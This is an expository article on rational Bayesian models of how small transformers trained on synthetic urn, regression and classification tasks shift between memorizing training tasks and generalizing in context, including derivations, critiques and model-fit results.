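# Rational models of how transformers choose between memorizing and generalizing in context

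## What are the memorizing and generalizing strategies, and when does a network switch between them?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, numbers or other symbols) and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, in many small steps. Each step shifts the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from what actually came next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network can still use the examples or other tokens in its input to adapt its predictions, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a language model's input contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually output the French for the fourth.

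A transformer that translates English into French after seeing a few examples in its prompt could be using either of two strategies. If its training data included plenty of English-to-French translation, it may have memorized the task and need the examples only to identify it. Or it may use a general method for inferring a rule from examples, which would work equally well on an invented language. The two strategies are hard to tell apart on familiar tasks, and only the general method works on new ones. Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training data, so researchers who want to separate the strategies train small transformers on artificial data, where they choose the tasks themselves.

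In these experiments, the same network can follow one strategy early in training and the other later, and the number of training tasks affects which one it follows. Rational models try to explain why using rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science introduced by John R. Anderson. It explains a learner's behaviour as the best adaptation to its data, given its goal and computational limits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to transformers and describes training as a Bayesian weighing of the two strategies.

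A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data arrive. Here the hypotheses are tasks, the rules that might have generated the input. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses given the data. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability.

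*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference. The network learns the inference rule once, during training. A single pass through the network then approximates the answer from Bayes' rule without explicitly calculating over a prior. This description doesn't specify which prior the network's behaviour corresponds to, and the memorizing and generalizing strategies correspond to different priors.

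### One experiment and two optimal predictors

In each experiment, the experimenters draw D tasks at random from a wide distribution and use the same tasks throughout training. A task is a rule for generating data, such as an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls, and D is called the task diversity. Each training sequence is fresh data from one of the D tasks, so the tasks recur but particular sequences almost never do. After N training steps, the experimenters test the network on fresh sequences from the D tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

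The network is compared with two Bayes-optimal predictors that have different priors. The prior of the memorizing predictor, M, covers only the D training tasks, while the prior of the generalizing predictor, G, is the full distribution from which those tasks were drawn. On average, no predictor can do better than M on the training tasks or better than G on new ones. "Memorizing" here means storing the list of training tasks, not the training sequences, and in most settings M depends on the context as much as G does.

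Wurgaft and colleagues write out M and G for three test beds. In balls and urns, each urn holds balls of m types in its own proportions, and a sequence records draws with replacement from one urn. The wide distribution is uniform over all possible proportions. Suppose the context holds n draws, of which n<sub>k</sub> are of type k. G adds one imaginary ball of each type to the tally and takes the resulting proportion:

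$$G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

This is the standard form, and Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive it for the same task under the name of a random topic model. (The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues prints the sequence length alone as the denominator, which would make the probabilities add up to more than one.) M instead averages over the D stored urns. If w<sub>d</sub>(k) is the proportion of type k in urn d, then

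$$M(k) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(d \mid \text{context})\, w_d(k), \qquad p(d \mid \text{context}) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{m} w_d(j)^{\,n_j}$$

In an example with two urns and two colours, the first urn gives red with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the context holds three reds and one blue. The generalizing strategy, G, gives red a probability of (3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67. For the memorizing strategy, M, the first urn would produce this context with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 and the second with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, a ratio of 16 to 1. The posterior is therefore 16/17 for the first urn and 1/17 for the second, and M gives red a probability of (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 0.76. If the balls came from the first urn, M's estimate is already close to the true probability of 0.8 after four draws.

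Now suppose the balls come from a third urn that is 60% red. After 100 draws with 60 reds, G gives red a probability of 61/102, or about 0.60. M has put almost all its weight on the first urn, so it gives 0.80, and more draws will not correct it.

Cagnetta and Christensen calculate M's advantage on the old urns. To pick the right urn out of D known ones, M needs a number of draws that grows only as the logarithm of D, and its remaining error shrinks exponentially with more draws. G has to estimate m − 1 free proportions from scratch, so its excess loss over a predictor given the true proportions shrinks only as (m − 1)/(2n) once the number of draws, n, far exceeds the number of ball types, m.

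The second test bed is linear regression. A task is a vector **w**, and each example pairs a random input vector **x** with a number y equal to **w**·**x** plus noise of variance σ². The context shows several such pairs and then an input whose y the network must predict. The wide distribution over **w** is a standard normal distribution. G is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and the best strength for the penalty is the noise variance. With the context inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector **y**, G estimates the task as

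$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_G = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}$$

M is a discrete posterior mean, a weighted average of the D stored vectors. The weight of each vector falls exponentially with the squared error that it makes on the context:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_M = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \pi_d \mathbf{w}_d, \qquad \pi_d \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - \mathbf{w}_d \cdot \mathbf{x}_i)^2\right)$$

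*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for any fixed context, M's estimate converges to that of ridge regression as D grows, because a large enough sample of vectors approximates the normal distribution. For any finite D, specializing still improves predictions on the old tasks. The gain is largest early in a sequence, when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the estimate has to rely more on the prior.

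Binary classification fits this scheme less neatly. Here a task is a single item-label pair, where the item is a random vector and the label is 0 or 1. Each training sequence contains many pairs sampled with replacement from the D stored ones, with noise added to the items. The sequence ends with another noisy copy of one of the items in the context, and the network must predict its label. M ignores the context. It compares this query with all D stored items and averages their labels, giving each a weight that falls exponentially with the item's squared distance from the query (after a rescaling for the noise). G instead compares the query with the items in the context and in effect copies the label of the nearest one. Many papers on classification call the first strategy "in-weights learning" and use "in-context learning" only for the second.

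### The threshold and the transience

The best-known evidence on the number of tasks comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on the regression task with 8-dimensional vectors, up to 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in total, regardless of D. With up to about 64 tasks, its error was close to M's, very low on old tasks and high on new ones. With more tasks, the network moved away from M and towards ridge regression, even when there were still far too few tasks for M itself to resemble ridge regression. At 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new vectors halfway between two old ones, where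 M failed.

To find a threshold in this gradual shift, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more data per task, either by increasing the batch size to 512 and then 1,024 sequences or by doubling the number of training steps. The threshold fell between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below it, the extra data pushed the network towards M, as one would expect with a fixed set of tasks, but above it, the extra data pushed the network towards ridge regression.

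The task-diversity threshold is the number of training tasks above which a network trained for a given time generalizes instead of memorizing. It depends on the network and its training as well as on the task. A smaller network with 4 layers had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold in the main network. Raising the dimension of the vectors from 8 to 16 and then to 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time. Researchers disagree about whether a network above the threshold would keep generalizing with more training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes, for a related task, a critical diversity above which a network never memorizes, while Wurgaft and colleagues expect networks to memorize eventually at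 the diversities they examined.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, instead studied what happens when training continues for much longer. They used 1,600 character classes, with 20 images each, from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten character images. Each training sequence had eight labeled images followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, and every class kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore succeed by copying the label of a matching image in the context or by retrieving the label from its weights.

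Two tests distinguished copying from retrieval. In the first, the context contained images from two classes, which the experimenters randomly labeled 0 and 1 for each sequence. Stored labels were therefore useless, and guessing would score 50%. In the second, the experimenters left the query's class out of the context, so copying could not help.

A 12-layer transformer first became good at copying, then gradually lost the ability, while retrieval slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study by Chan and colleagues used the same settings but stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, so the ability looked permanent. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Repeated data cannot explain the decline, because 50 million steps with batches of 32 cover at most 1.6 billion of the roughly 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible sequences.

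Transience is the loss, with further training, of a network's ability to generalize in context. Singh and colleagues found it at every network depth they tried, and also with data built from a language model's word embeddings, whenever copying had emerged at all. With more classes, the ability peaked higher and declined more slowly. Penalizing the squared size of the weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least for the length of their runs. They used only two random seeds per experiment, though the results agreed across seeds.

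Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) report both findings in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. They used the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, trained one network for each power of two as D, from 2 to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million), and tracked the loss on new tasks during training. With 2 to 8 tasks, the network never generalized. With 16 to 64, it generalized partially, and the loss on new tasks did not rise again. With 128 to 2,048, it matched ridge regression for a while and then got worse, and after 500,000 steps its performance was between that of ridge regression and M. With 4,096 or more, it generalized and continued to do so.

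Panwar and colleagues call the decline "forgetting" and note that it occurs at exactly the values of D for which the final network matches neither predictor. This suggests that Raventós and colleagues saw a middle to the transition partly because training stopped while these networks were still moving from G to M.

Carroll and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with a 2-layer network. They summarized the predictions of all their networks over training with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. They did not include M or G in the analysis, but the second direction still lined up with the difference between the two predictors. The first two directions together captured only 27.5% of the variation. At intermediate D, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression on their way to M.

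### A map of the two regions

To compare networks across settings, Wurgaft and colleagues needed a single number for how close a network's predictions are to M or to G. Let h be the trained network and d a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. For regression they use the mean squared difference. For urns and classification they use a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The relative distance is

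$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r + 1}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}$$

If the network predicts exactly like G, then d(h, G) is zero and d(h, M) equals d(G, M), so r is −1 and the score is 0. If it predicts exactly like M, the score is 1. In the two-urn example, using the difference between probabilities as the distance, a network that gave red a probability of 0.74 would score 0.75, since 0.74 is three-quarters of the way from G's 0.67 to M's 0.76.

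The formula treats the network as a point on a line between the two predictors. When a network lies well off that line, the score can fall below 0 or above 1, and Wurgaft and colleagues then clip it to 0 or 1. A network that resembles neither predictor, as can happen very early in training, may still get an intermediate score, so they also report the absolute distances.

For each configuration they trained 11 networks, with D between 4 and 4,096, for 100,000 steps, and plotted the score against N and D. The plot has two regions separated by a fairly narrow band. Networks with few training tasks are close to M almost from the beginning, while those with many are close to G and often still close to it when training stops. Memorization extends to larger values of D as N increases.

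Both older findings follow from this boundary. The threshold is where the score crosses from M to G as D increases with N fixed. Transience is the crossing from G back to M as N increases, with D fixed at an intermediate value. Wurgaft and colleagues illustrate transience with 256 urns, 64 regression vectors and 512 item-label pairs. The evidence is weakest for classification, where often only one or two values of D show a clear rise and fall.

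Cagnetta and Christensen saw the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on 512 urns with 32 ball types. At first, its loss on old and new urns fell together towards the level of G. Later, its loss on the old urns fell further, to the level of M, while its loss on new urns rose.

### Why G is a puzzle

The training objective favours M over G because every training sequence comes from one of the D tasks, which gives M the lowest training loss any predictor can attain. A network that fully minimized its loss would therefore end up at M for every finite D. For that reason, Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalization in this setting "rather paradoxical". Yet Raventós and colleagues found that networks above their threshold stayed at a higher loss than M's and moved closer to G when they received more data.

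Limited capacity does not fully explain why a network generalizes. A network with too few weights to store 16,384 vectors will not reach M, but it could fall short of M in many ways, and Wurgaft and colleagues ask why it should arrive at the one that matches the true process behind the tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested one alternative by blurring M's prior, replacing each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud whose width they tuned for the best results on new tasks. At moderate values of D, the transformer still did better than this blurred M. Capacity is even less useful for explaining transience, because a network that generalizes at one step and memorizes at a later one has the same number of weights at both.

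Panwar and colleagues suggest that forgetting may come from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. This would explain why G appears early, if G is the simpler of the two. Carroll and colleagues reply that a preference for simplicity does not explain why G then fades, while a preference for accuracy explains the fading but not the early appearance.

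The fading is especially odd in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because the network already labelled every training query correctly, and copying was enough to do so. Further training could only lower the loss slightly by making the predictions more confident, yet over millions of steps the network lost a general ability while making that small gain.

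## How does the rational model treat training as a choice between strategies?

Wurgaft and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine a preference for simple predictors with a preference for accurate ones. Their model treats the memorizing predictor (M) and the generalizing predictor (G) as competing hypotheses about the training data. The simpler hypothesis starts with the higher probability, and the data gradually shift the odds towards the more accurate one. The model predicts the network's output at each point in training by averaging the outputs of M and G, weighted by their current probabilities.

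### Explaining behaviour by the problem it solves

*Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) distinguishes between mechanistic and purposive explanations. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts and how they cause its behaviour. A purposive explanation starts from the problem that the behaviour solves, as when a biologist explains the heart by the need to pump blood. Most research on cognition had been mechanistic, and Chater and Oaksford thought it made the mind look like a collection of arbitrary mechanisms with arbitrary limits.

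In *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, Anderson set out to predict behaviour without modelling the mechanism that produces it. The researcher specifies the system's goal, the structure of its environment and its computational constraints, then works out what behaviour would be optimal. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

Chater and Oaksford illustrate the method with human memory, explaining gradual forgetting as a good response to the environment rather than a defect in storage or retrieval. A fact that someone read one sentence ago is likely to be useful in the next sentence, while a fact last mentioned several days ago probably isn't. If searching memory takes effort, it makes sense to keep the facts most likely to be needed easiest to reach, and to stop searching when another item isn't expected to be worth the effort of looking for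 it. Anderson's model of how the need for information declines predicts that the chance of recalling something falls as a power of the time elapsed.

Later work gave the constraints a larger role. Lieder and Griffiths (*Resource-rational analysis*, 2020) treat human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources. They argue that this view can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, 2015) place this kind of analysis between a description of the problem and a description of the algorithm that solves it. The rational model of transformers, which Goodman also helped develop, applies the same idea to G. Using G instead of M would be a mistake for an ideal learner, but it may not be for a learner that extracts little from each example and finds complex predictors hard to acquire.

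The parts of a rational analysis correspond as follows:

| Part of the analysis | Human memory | Training a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make facts available when they are likely to be needed | Predict the next token |
| Environment | How the need for a fact declines after its last use | Fresh sequences from D recurring tasks |
| Constraints | Searching each item has a fixed cost | Loss falls slowly with more training, and simple predictors are easier to learn |
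| Optimal behaviour | Stop searching when the expected gain is below the cost | Average M and G, weighted by their posterior probabilities |
| Test | Human forgetting | The trained network's predictions |

The rational model of the transformer depends mostly on its two constraints. Both are regularities that researchers have observed in neural networks, and all three of the model's adjustable numbers come from them. The analysis doesn't assume a particular mechanism, so the network need not contain separate components for M and G or calculate any probabilities as it trains.

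Chater and Oaksford warn that a system can perform nearly optimally without behaving much like the optimal solution. For example, a traveller planning a route through many towns may find several short routes that have little in common with each other or with the shortest one. Similarly, when D is large, M and G have nearly the same loss on the training tasks but can make very different predictions on new ones. The rational model therefore has to specify which predictor training finds, as well as assume that it finds a good one.

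### One Bayesian predictor or an average of two

Earlier Bayesian accounts explain in-context learning with a single predictor. According to Raventós and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed that a transformer learns a prior over the tasks in its training data and then uses the prompt to retrieve the relevant ones. Wurgaft and colleagues class this as an account of M alone. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, that "perfectly pretrained" language models average over hypotheses in a Bayesian way.

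Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a more detailed version. They generate each training prompt by picking one of several types of task, such as linear regression or regression on a set of curves, then a function of that type, then noisy examples of the function. Under squared error, the best predictor is the posterior mean, which averages over all the functions that could have produced the examples, weighted by their probability. A trained network's error is the sum of the Bayes gap, which measures how far the network is from this predictor, and the posterior variance, the uncertainty that even the best predictor cannot remove. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap. The bound shrinks with more and longer training prompts, down to a floor that depends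 on how many features the network has.

When all the training data come from D fixed tasks, M is the best predictor, so a network that behaves like G still has a Bayes gap. A bound on this gap does not predict that the network will pass close to G on its way to M, or that it will stay near G longer when D is larger.

Wurgaft and colleagues add a second level of inference above the first. Within M or G, the hypotheses are tasks and the evidence is the current context. At the upper level, the hypotheses are M and G themselves, and the evidence is the training data. Because each hypothesis at the upper level is itself a Bayesian predictor, they call the model hierarchical. If S is the training data and s is the sequence in the network's input, the model's prediction is

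$$h_{\text{pred}}(\text{next} \mid s) = P(M \mid S)\,M(\text{next} \mid s) + P(G \mid S)\,G(\text{next} \mid s)$$

The two weights add up to one because the model includes only these two hypotheses. An earlier method by Park and colleagues also describes a network as a blend of predictors, but it fits new weights for every combination of N and D. That would take more than 900 numbers for many of the settings Wurgaft and colleagues studied. The rational model instead uses a formula for how the weights depend on N and D.

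The second level also changes what it means to call a network Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called generalization above their threshold "non-Bayesian" because G is not the optimal predictor for the D training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that G is optimal for the full distribution of tasks, and that a Bayesian learner that prefers simple predictors can reasonably choose it. In their view, whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on what we assume about the learner.

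### From Bayes' rule to the weight on M

The derivation starts with the posterior odds, the ratio of the two probabilities after training:

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(G \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid G)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The first factor on the right is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the training data are under each predictor. The second is the prior odds, the preference between M and G before any data arrive. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of the posterior odds, written η (eta), is positive when M is more probable than G and negative when it is less probable.

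Wurgaft and colleagues connect this to a network by identifying each predictor with the set of all weight settings that make the network compute it. All the settings in a set make the same predictions and so assign the same probability to the training data, which means the Bayes factor depends only on the predictors. A predictor's prior probability is then the total probability of its set, given the network's design and training procedure. Nobody knows how to calculate this total for M or G, so the model uses a formula based on simplicity instead.

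A predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. Let L<sub>M</sub> and L<sub>G</sub> be the average losses of M and G on sequences from the D training tasks, and let ΔL = L<sub>G</sub> − L<sub>M</sub>. After n independent observations, the logarithm of the Bayes factor favoring M over G is nΔL. ΔL is positive because M is optimal on the training tasks, and it shrinks as D grows because M and G become more alike.

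Even a small ΔL adds up quickly for an ideal learner. In the earlier two-urn example, after three reds and one blue, M gave red a probability of 0.76 and G gave it 0.67. If the two urns are equally common in training, M's average loss on the next ball is about 0.023 lower than G's. A hundred independent predictions, each made after these same draws, would multiply the odds on M by about e<sup>2.3</sup>, or 10.

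Neural networks make less efficient use of their data, so the model replaces the number of training steps with a smaller effective sample size, N<sub>eff</sub>. It assumes that the network's loss falls as a power law,

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where L(∞) is the loss that the network approaches with unlimited training, A sets the size of the remaining excess, and α sets how fast the excess shrinks. Wurgaft and colleagues then define N<sub>eff</sub> as a ratio. The numerator adds up the excess loss over all N steps, and the denominator is the average loss of a predictor Q, which stands for either M or G:

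$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L_Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(L(n) - L(\infty)\bigr) = \frac{A}{L_Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, which works when α is between 0 and 1. The constant γ (gamma) combines A, L<sub>Q</sub> and the factor 1/(1 − α) from the integral with the effects of batch size and sequence length. If α is 0.5, for example, training for 100 times as many steps provides only 10 times as much evidence.

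**The prior odds.** The Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that implements it. A string of random coin flips spells out a particular program of K bits with probability 2<sup>−K</sup>, so a natural prior gives each predictor a probability proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, and every extra bit halves it. Because a transformer may not find complexity costly in the same proportion, the model raises K to an adjustable power β (beta):

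$$P(Q) \propto 2^{-K_Q^{\beta}}$$

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing each predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor M must store the D tasks, so its estimated complexity K<sub>M</sub> grows with D, while the generalizing predictor's K<sub>G</sub> does not. The log prior odds of M over G are −ln 2 · (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>), where ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms.

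Adding the two parts gives the central equation:

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

The first term is the evidence for M and the second is the penalty for M's extra complexity. The experimenters choose N and D, and they calculate ΔL and the two complexities from the predictors. They fit α, β and γ to the predictions of the trained networks. In principle, they could estimate α from the network's loss curve instead, which would make the link to power-law learning easier to check.

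Wurgaft and colleagues abbreviate the penalty as ΔK(D)<sup>β</sup>, where each complexity is raised to the power β before the difference is taken. For example, if K<sub>G</sub> is 10,000 bits, K<sub>M</sub> is 40,000 bits and β is 0.5, the powers are 100 and 200, so the penalty is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The notation is easy to misread as raising the difference itself to the power β, which would give about 173 in this example and a penalty of about 120.

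The penalty depends heavily on β. With the same two complexities, it would be about 20,800 if β were 1 and zero if β were 0, because both powers would then equal 1. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the best-fitting β falls as they widen the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They suggest that the complexity penalty is weaker in larger networks, which therefore memorize more.

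To get the weights, the model converts the log odds back to a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$P(M \mid S) = \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}, \qquad P(G \mid S) = 1 - \sigma(\eta)$$

The table below applies these weights to two contexts from the urn example. The first has three reds and one blue. The second has 60 reds in 100 draws from a new urn that is 60% red. For the second context, G predicts 0.60 and M predicts 0.80.

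| η | Weight on M | Probability of red after 3 reds and 1 blue | Probability of red after 60 reds in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.667 | 0.599 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.716 | 0.699 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.764 | 0.799 |

The blend is almost indistinguishable from G when η is −5 and from M when η is 5, so the network should look like a mixture only while η is close to zero.

### Why G comes before M

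At the start of training there is no evidence, so η equals minus the complexity penalty. The penalty is positive because M has to store its list of tasks, so almost all the weight is on G. The penalty stays the same during training, but the evidence term grows as long as α is less than 1 and M has the lower loss. Eventually the evidence outweighs the penalty, and the weight moves to M.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the penalty is 20, so that η is 0.1√N − 20. At the start, the weight on M is about two in a billion. The odds move towards M from the first step, but after 22,500 steps η is still −5 and the blend looks like G. The two predictors have equal weight at 40,000 steps, and by 62,500 steps η is 5 and the blend looks like M.

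The number of tasks affects both terms. With few tasks, M takes little space to store and is much more accurate than G on the training data, so the weight moves to M almost immediately. With many tasks, the penalty is large and ΔL is small, so the evidence takes much longer to outweigh the penalty. If training stops before it does, the network still generalizes. The task-diversity threshold and transience both follow from the line where η equals zero, and solving for N on that line gives the crossover time.

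This answers the objection that Carroll and colleagues raised against explanations based on simplicity alone. Their own Bayesian account uses a different theory of complexity and gives posterior odds of a similar form, but without the power law for learning. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Elmoznino and colleagues also derived a trade-off between loss and complexity in a theoretical analysis.

The explanation covers the order in which M and G appear, but not the start of training. An untrained network predicts poorly, whereas the equation at N = 0 describes one that already generalizes almost perfectly. In linear regression, a network may first learn to give the same answer every time, the average over all tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only after a minimum amount of training. To find that point, they calculate the blend of M and G closest to the network's outputs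 and wait until the remaining mismatch is small. Adding a hypothesis for the constant answer would fit the same logic, since that answer is even simpler than G and much less accurate.

The equation includes only two candidates, the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G, so it cannot explain why a network that doesn't reach M ends up at G rather than at some other predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues chose these two after observing that trained networks behaved like one or the other. The prior explains why G beats M early in training, but explaining why G also beats every other simple predictor would require comparing it with them.

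### How well the derivation holds up

The definition of N<sub>eff</sub> is the weakest step. Wurgaft and colleagues describe its numerator as the loss that the network has removed in N updates, but the formula adds up the excess loss that remains at each step. The loss removed between step 1 and step N is A(1 − N<sup>−α</sup>), which can never exceed A. If that were the numerator, the evidence for M would level off, and a large enough penalty would keep the network at G forever. The sum has no ceiling, so the prediction that networks eventually memorize depends on using the sum.

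The sum also oddly implies that a network whose loss reached its final value immediately would have an effective sample size of zero, because it would have no excess loss to add up, while a network that learned slowly would have a larger one. The formula makes more sense as a direct assumption that the n-th update adds evidence in proportion to n<sup>−α</sup>, perhaps because there is less left to learn from later updates. This assumption gives the same N<sup>1−α</sup> without the ratio, but it makes the power law for evidence a hypothesis to test against trained networks rather than a consequence of the power law for loss.

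Treating γ as a constant is also a problem, because its definition contains L<sub>Q</sub>, the average loss of a predictor, and the derivation does not specify which predictor. If M and G each used their own loss, M's log-likelihood would be −N<sub>eff</sub>L<sub>M</sub>, and the L<sub>M</sub> in the denominator of N<sub>eff</sub> would cancel the L<sub>M</sub> that multiplies it, leaving −AN<sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α). G's log-likelihood would reduce to the same expression, so the evidence terms would cancel and η would contain only the complexity penalty.

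The model therefore needs one reference loss for both predictors. G's loss would be a reasonable choice because G ignores the list of training tasks, so its average loss should be about the same for every D. M's loss changes with D, so using it would make γ change too. Fitting a single γ for all values of D avoids the cancellation, but it assumes that A and α are the same for networks trained on very different numbers of tasks.

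The last difficulty concerns what happens within a context. In the model, training fixes the weights on M and G, and they stay the same whatever the network is reading. In the appendix, Wurgaft and colleagues call this weight a "pretraining prior" and multiply it directly by each predictor's output. A full Bayesian average would treat it as a prior in the usual sense and update it with the current sequence s:

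$$P(M \mid S, s) \propto P(M \mid S)\,P(s \mid M)$$

Wakayama and Suzuki's best predictor gives the wrong types of task a weight that falls exponentially as examples accumulate in the prompt.

The difference can be large on new tasks. The 100 draws from the new urn are about 8,500 times more probable under G than under M, since neither of M's stored urns is close to 60% red. If η is 5 after training, the model with fixed weights gives red a probability of 0.80. With updating, the weight on M drops from 0.993 to about 0.02, and the model predicts the correct probability, 0.60. A network that updated the weights on M and G could mostly use M on old tasks and still generalize to new ones, whereas the fixed-weight model predicts that the network would have lost the ability to generalize.

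The two versions are much harder to tell apart on training tasks. Suppose 100 draws from the urn that is 80% red produce 80 reds. This context favours M by a factor of about 5, so updating would raise the weight on M from 0.50 to 0.83. But M and G now give the next draw a 0.80 and 0.79 probability of being red, so the change in weights hardly affects the blended prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues compare their model's predictions with those of trained networks only on sequences from the training tasks.

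## How closely does the model fit trained transformers, and what does the fit leave untested?

The rational model closely reproduces the predictions of small transformers on sequences from the training tasks, with only three fitted numbers for every 11 networks. This fit is good evidence about where networks switch from the generalizing predictor (G) to the memorizing predictor (M), but weaker evidence about what happens during the switch.

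### Fitting three numbers to a map

Wurgaft and colleagues trained very small transformers using GPT-NeoX, an openly available design. Each network represented a token by 64 numbers and had one attention head per layer, and the networks for balls and urns had a single layer. In each experimental setting, they trained networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks, doubling the number from one network to the next, and recorded each network's predictions at many points during the 100,000 training steps. The larger sets of tasks contained the smaller ones.

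Each map is a grid with one cell for each combination of D and training step. Varying the context length, the number of ball types or vector dimensions, and the width of the feed-forward layers produced 72 maps of 11 training runs each, or 792 runs in total.

In each map, an optimizer fitted α, β and γ so that the blend of M and G came as close as possible to the networks' outputs on 80% of the cells. Here α sets how quickly evidence accumulates, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ sets how much weight the evidence has overall. The optimizer minimized the mean squared error in regression and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the other two settings. The remaining 20% of the cells were held out to test the fit.

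| Setting | Measure of fit to the networks' predictions | Average fit | Correlation between the weight on M and relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Spearman rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An R² of 0.97 means that the blend's squared error was 3% of the variance in the network's outputs. The paper doesn't define agreement, but it is presumably the share of queries for which the blend and the network favour the same label. With two equally common labels, guessing would give an agreement of 0.5.

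Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank before comparing two lists, so it equals 1 whenever both lists are in the same order, however much the values differ. If a network gave three ball types probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a blend that gave them 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 would still have a perfect rank correlation.

High scores are also easier to get than they seem, because M and G make similar predictions on training tasks once the context is long enough. In regression with 8-dimensional vectors and 32 examples, G makes large errors until it has seen about 8 examples, after which its predictions nearly match M's. By a rough calculation, G alone would reach an R² of about 0.9 when predicting a network that behaved exactly like M, if the score covers every position in the sequence. The blend's R² of 0.97 is clearly better, but 0.9 is a fairer baseline for it than zero.

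The last column of the table is more informative, because relative distance takes account of how far apart M and G are. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that they didn't fit the model to the relative distances. In regression, however, fitting the predictions comes to almost the same thing. Let p be the model's weight on M, and let d(M, G) be the mean squared difference between the two predictors. Before any clipping of the relative distance, the blend's mean squared error against the network is

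$$E = E_{\min} + (p - d_{\text{rel}})^2\, d(M, G)$$

where E<sub>min</sub> is the error of the best possible blend. Only the second term depends on α, β and γ, so the optimizer is in effect matching p to the relative distance. It gives most weight to cells where M and G differ most, which are the ones with few tasks. The correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that a formula with three adjustable numbers can describe a whole map, but it isn't a second, independent success.

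It does show that the formula fits only slightly worse than the separate weights Park and colleagues tuned for each cell. No formula can beat cell-by-cell tuning on the cells used for the fit. But the tuned weights give no prediction for other cells and don't explain why the weight changes.

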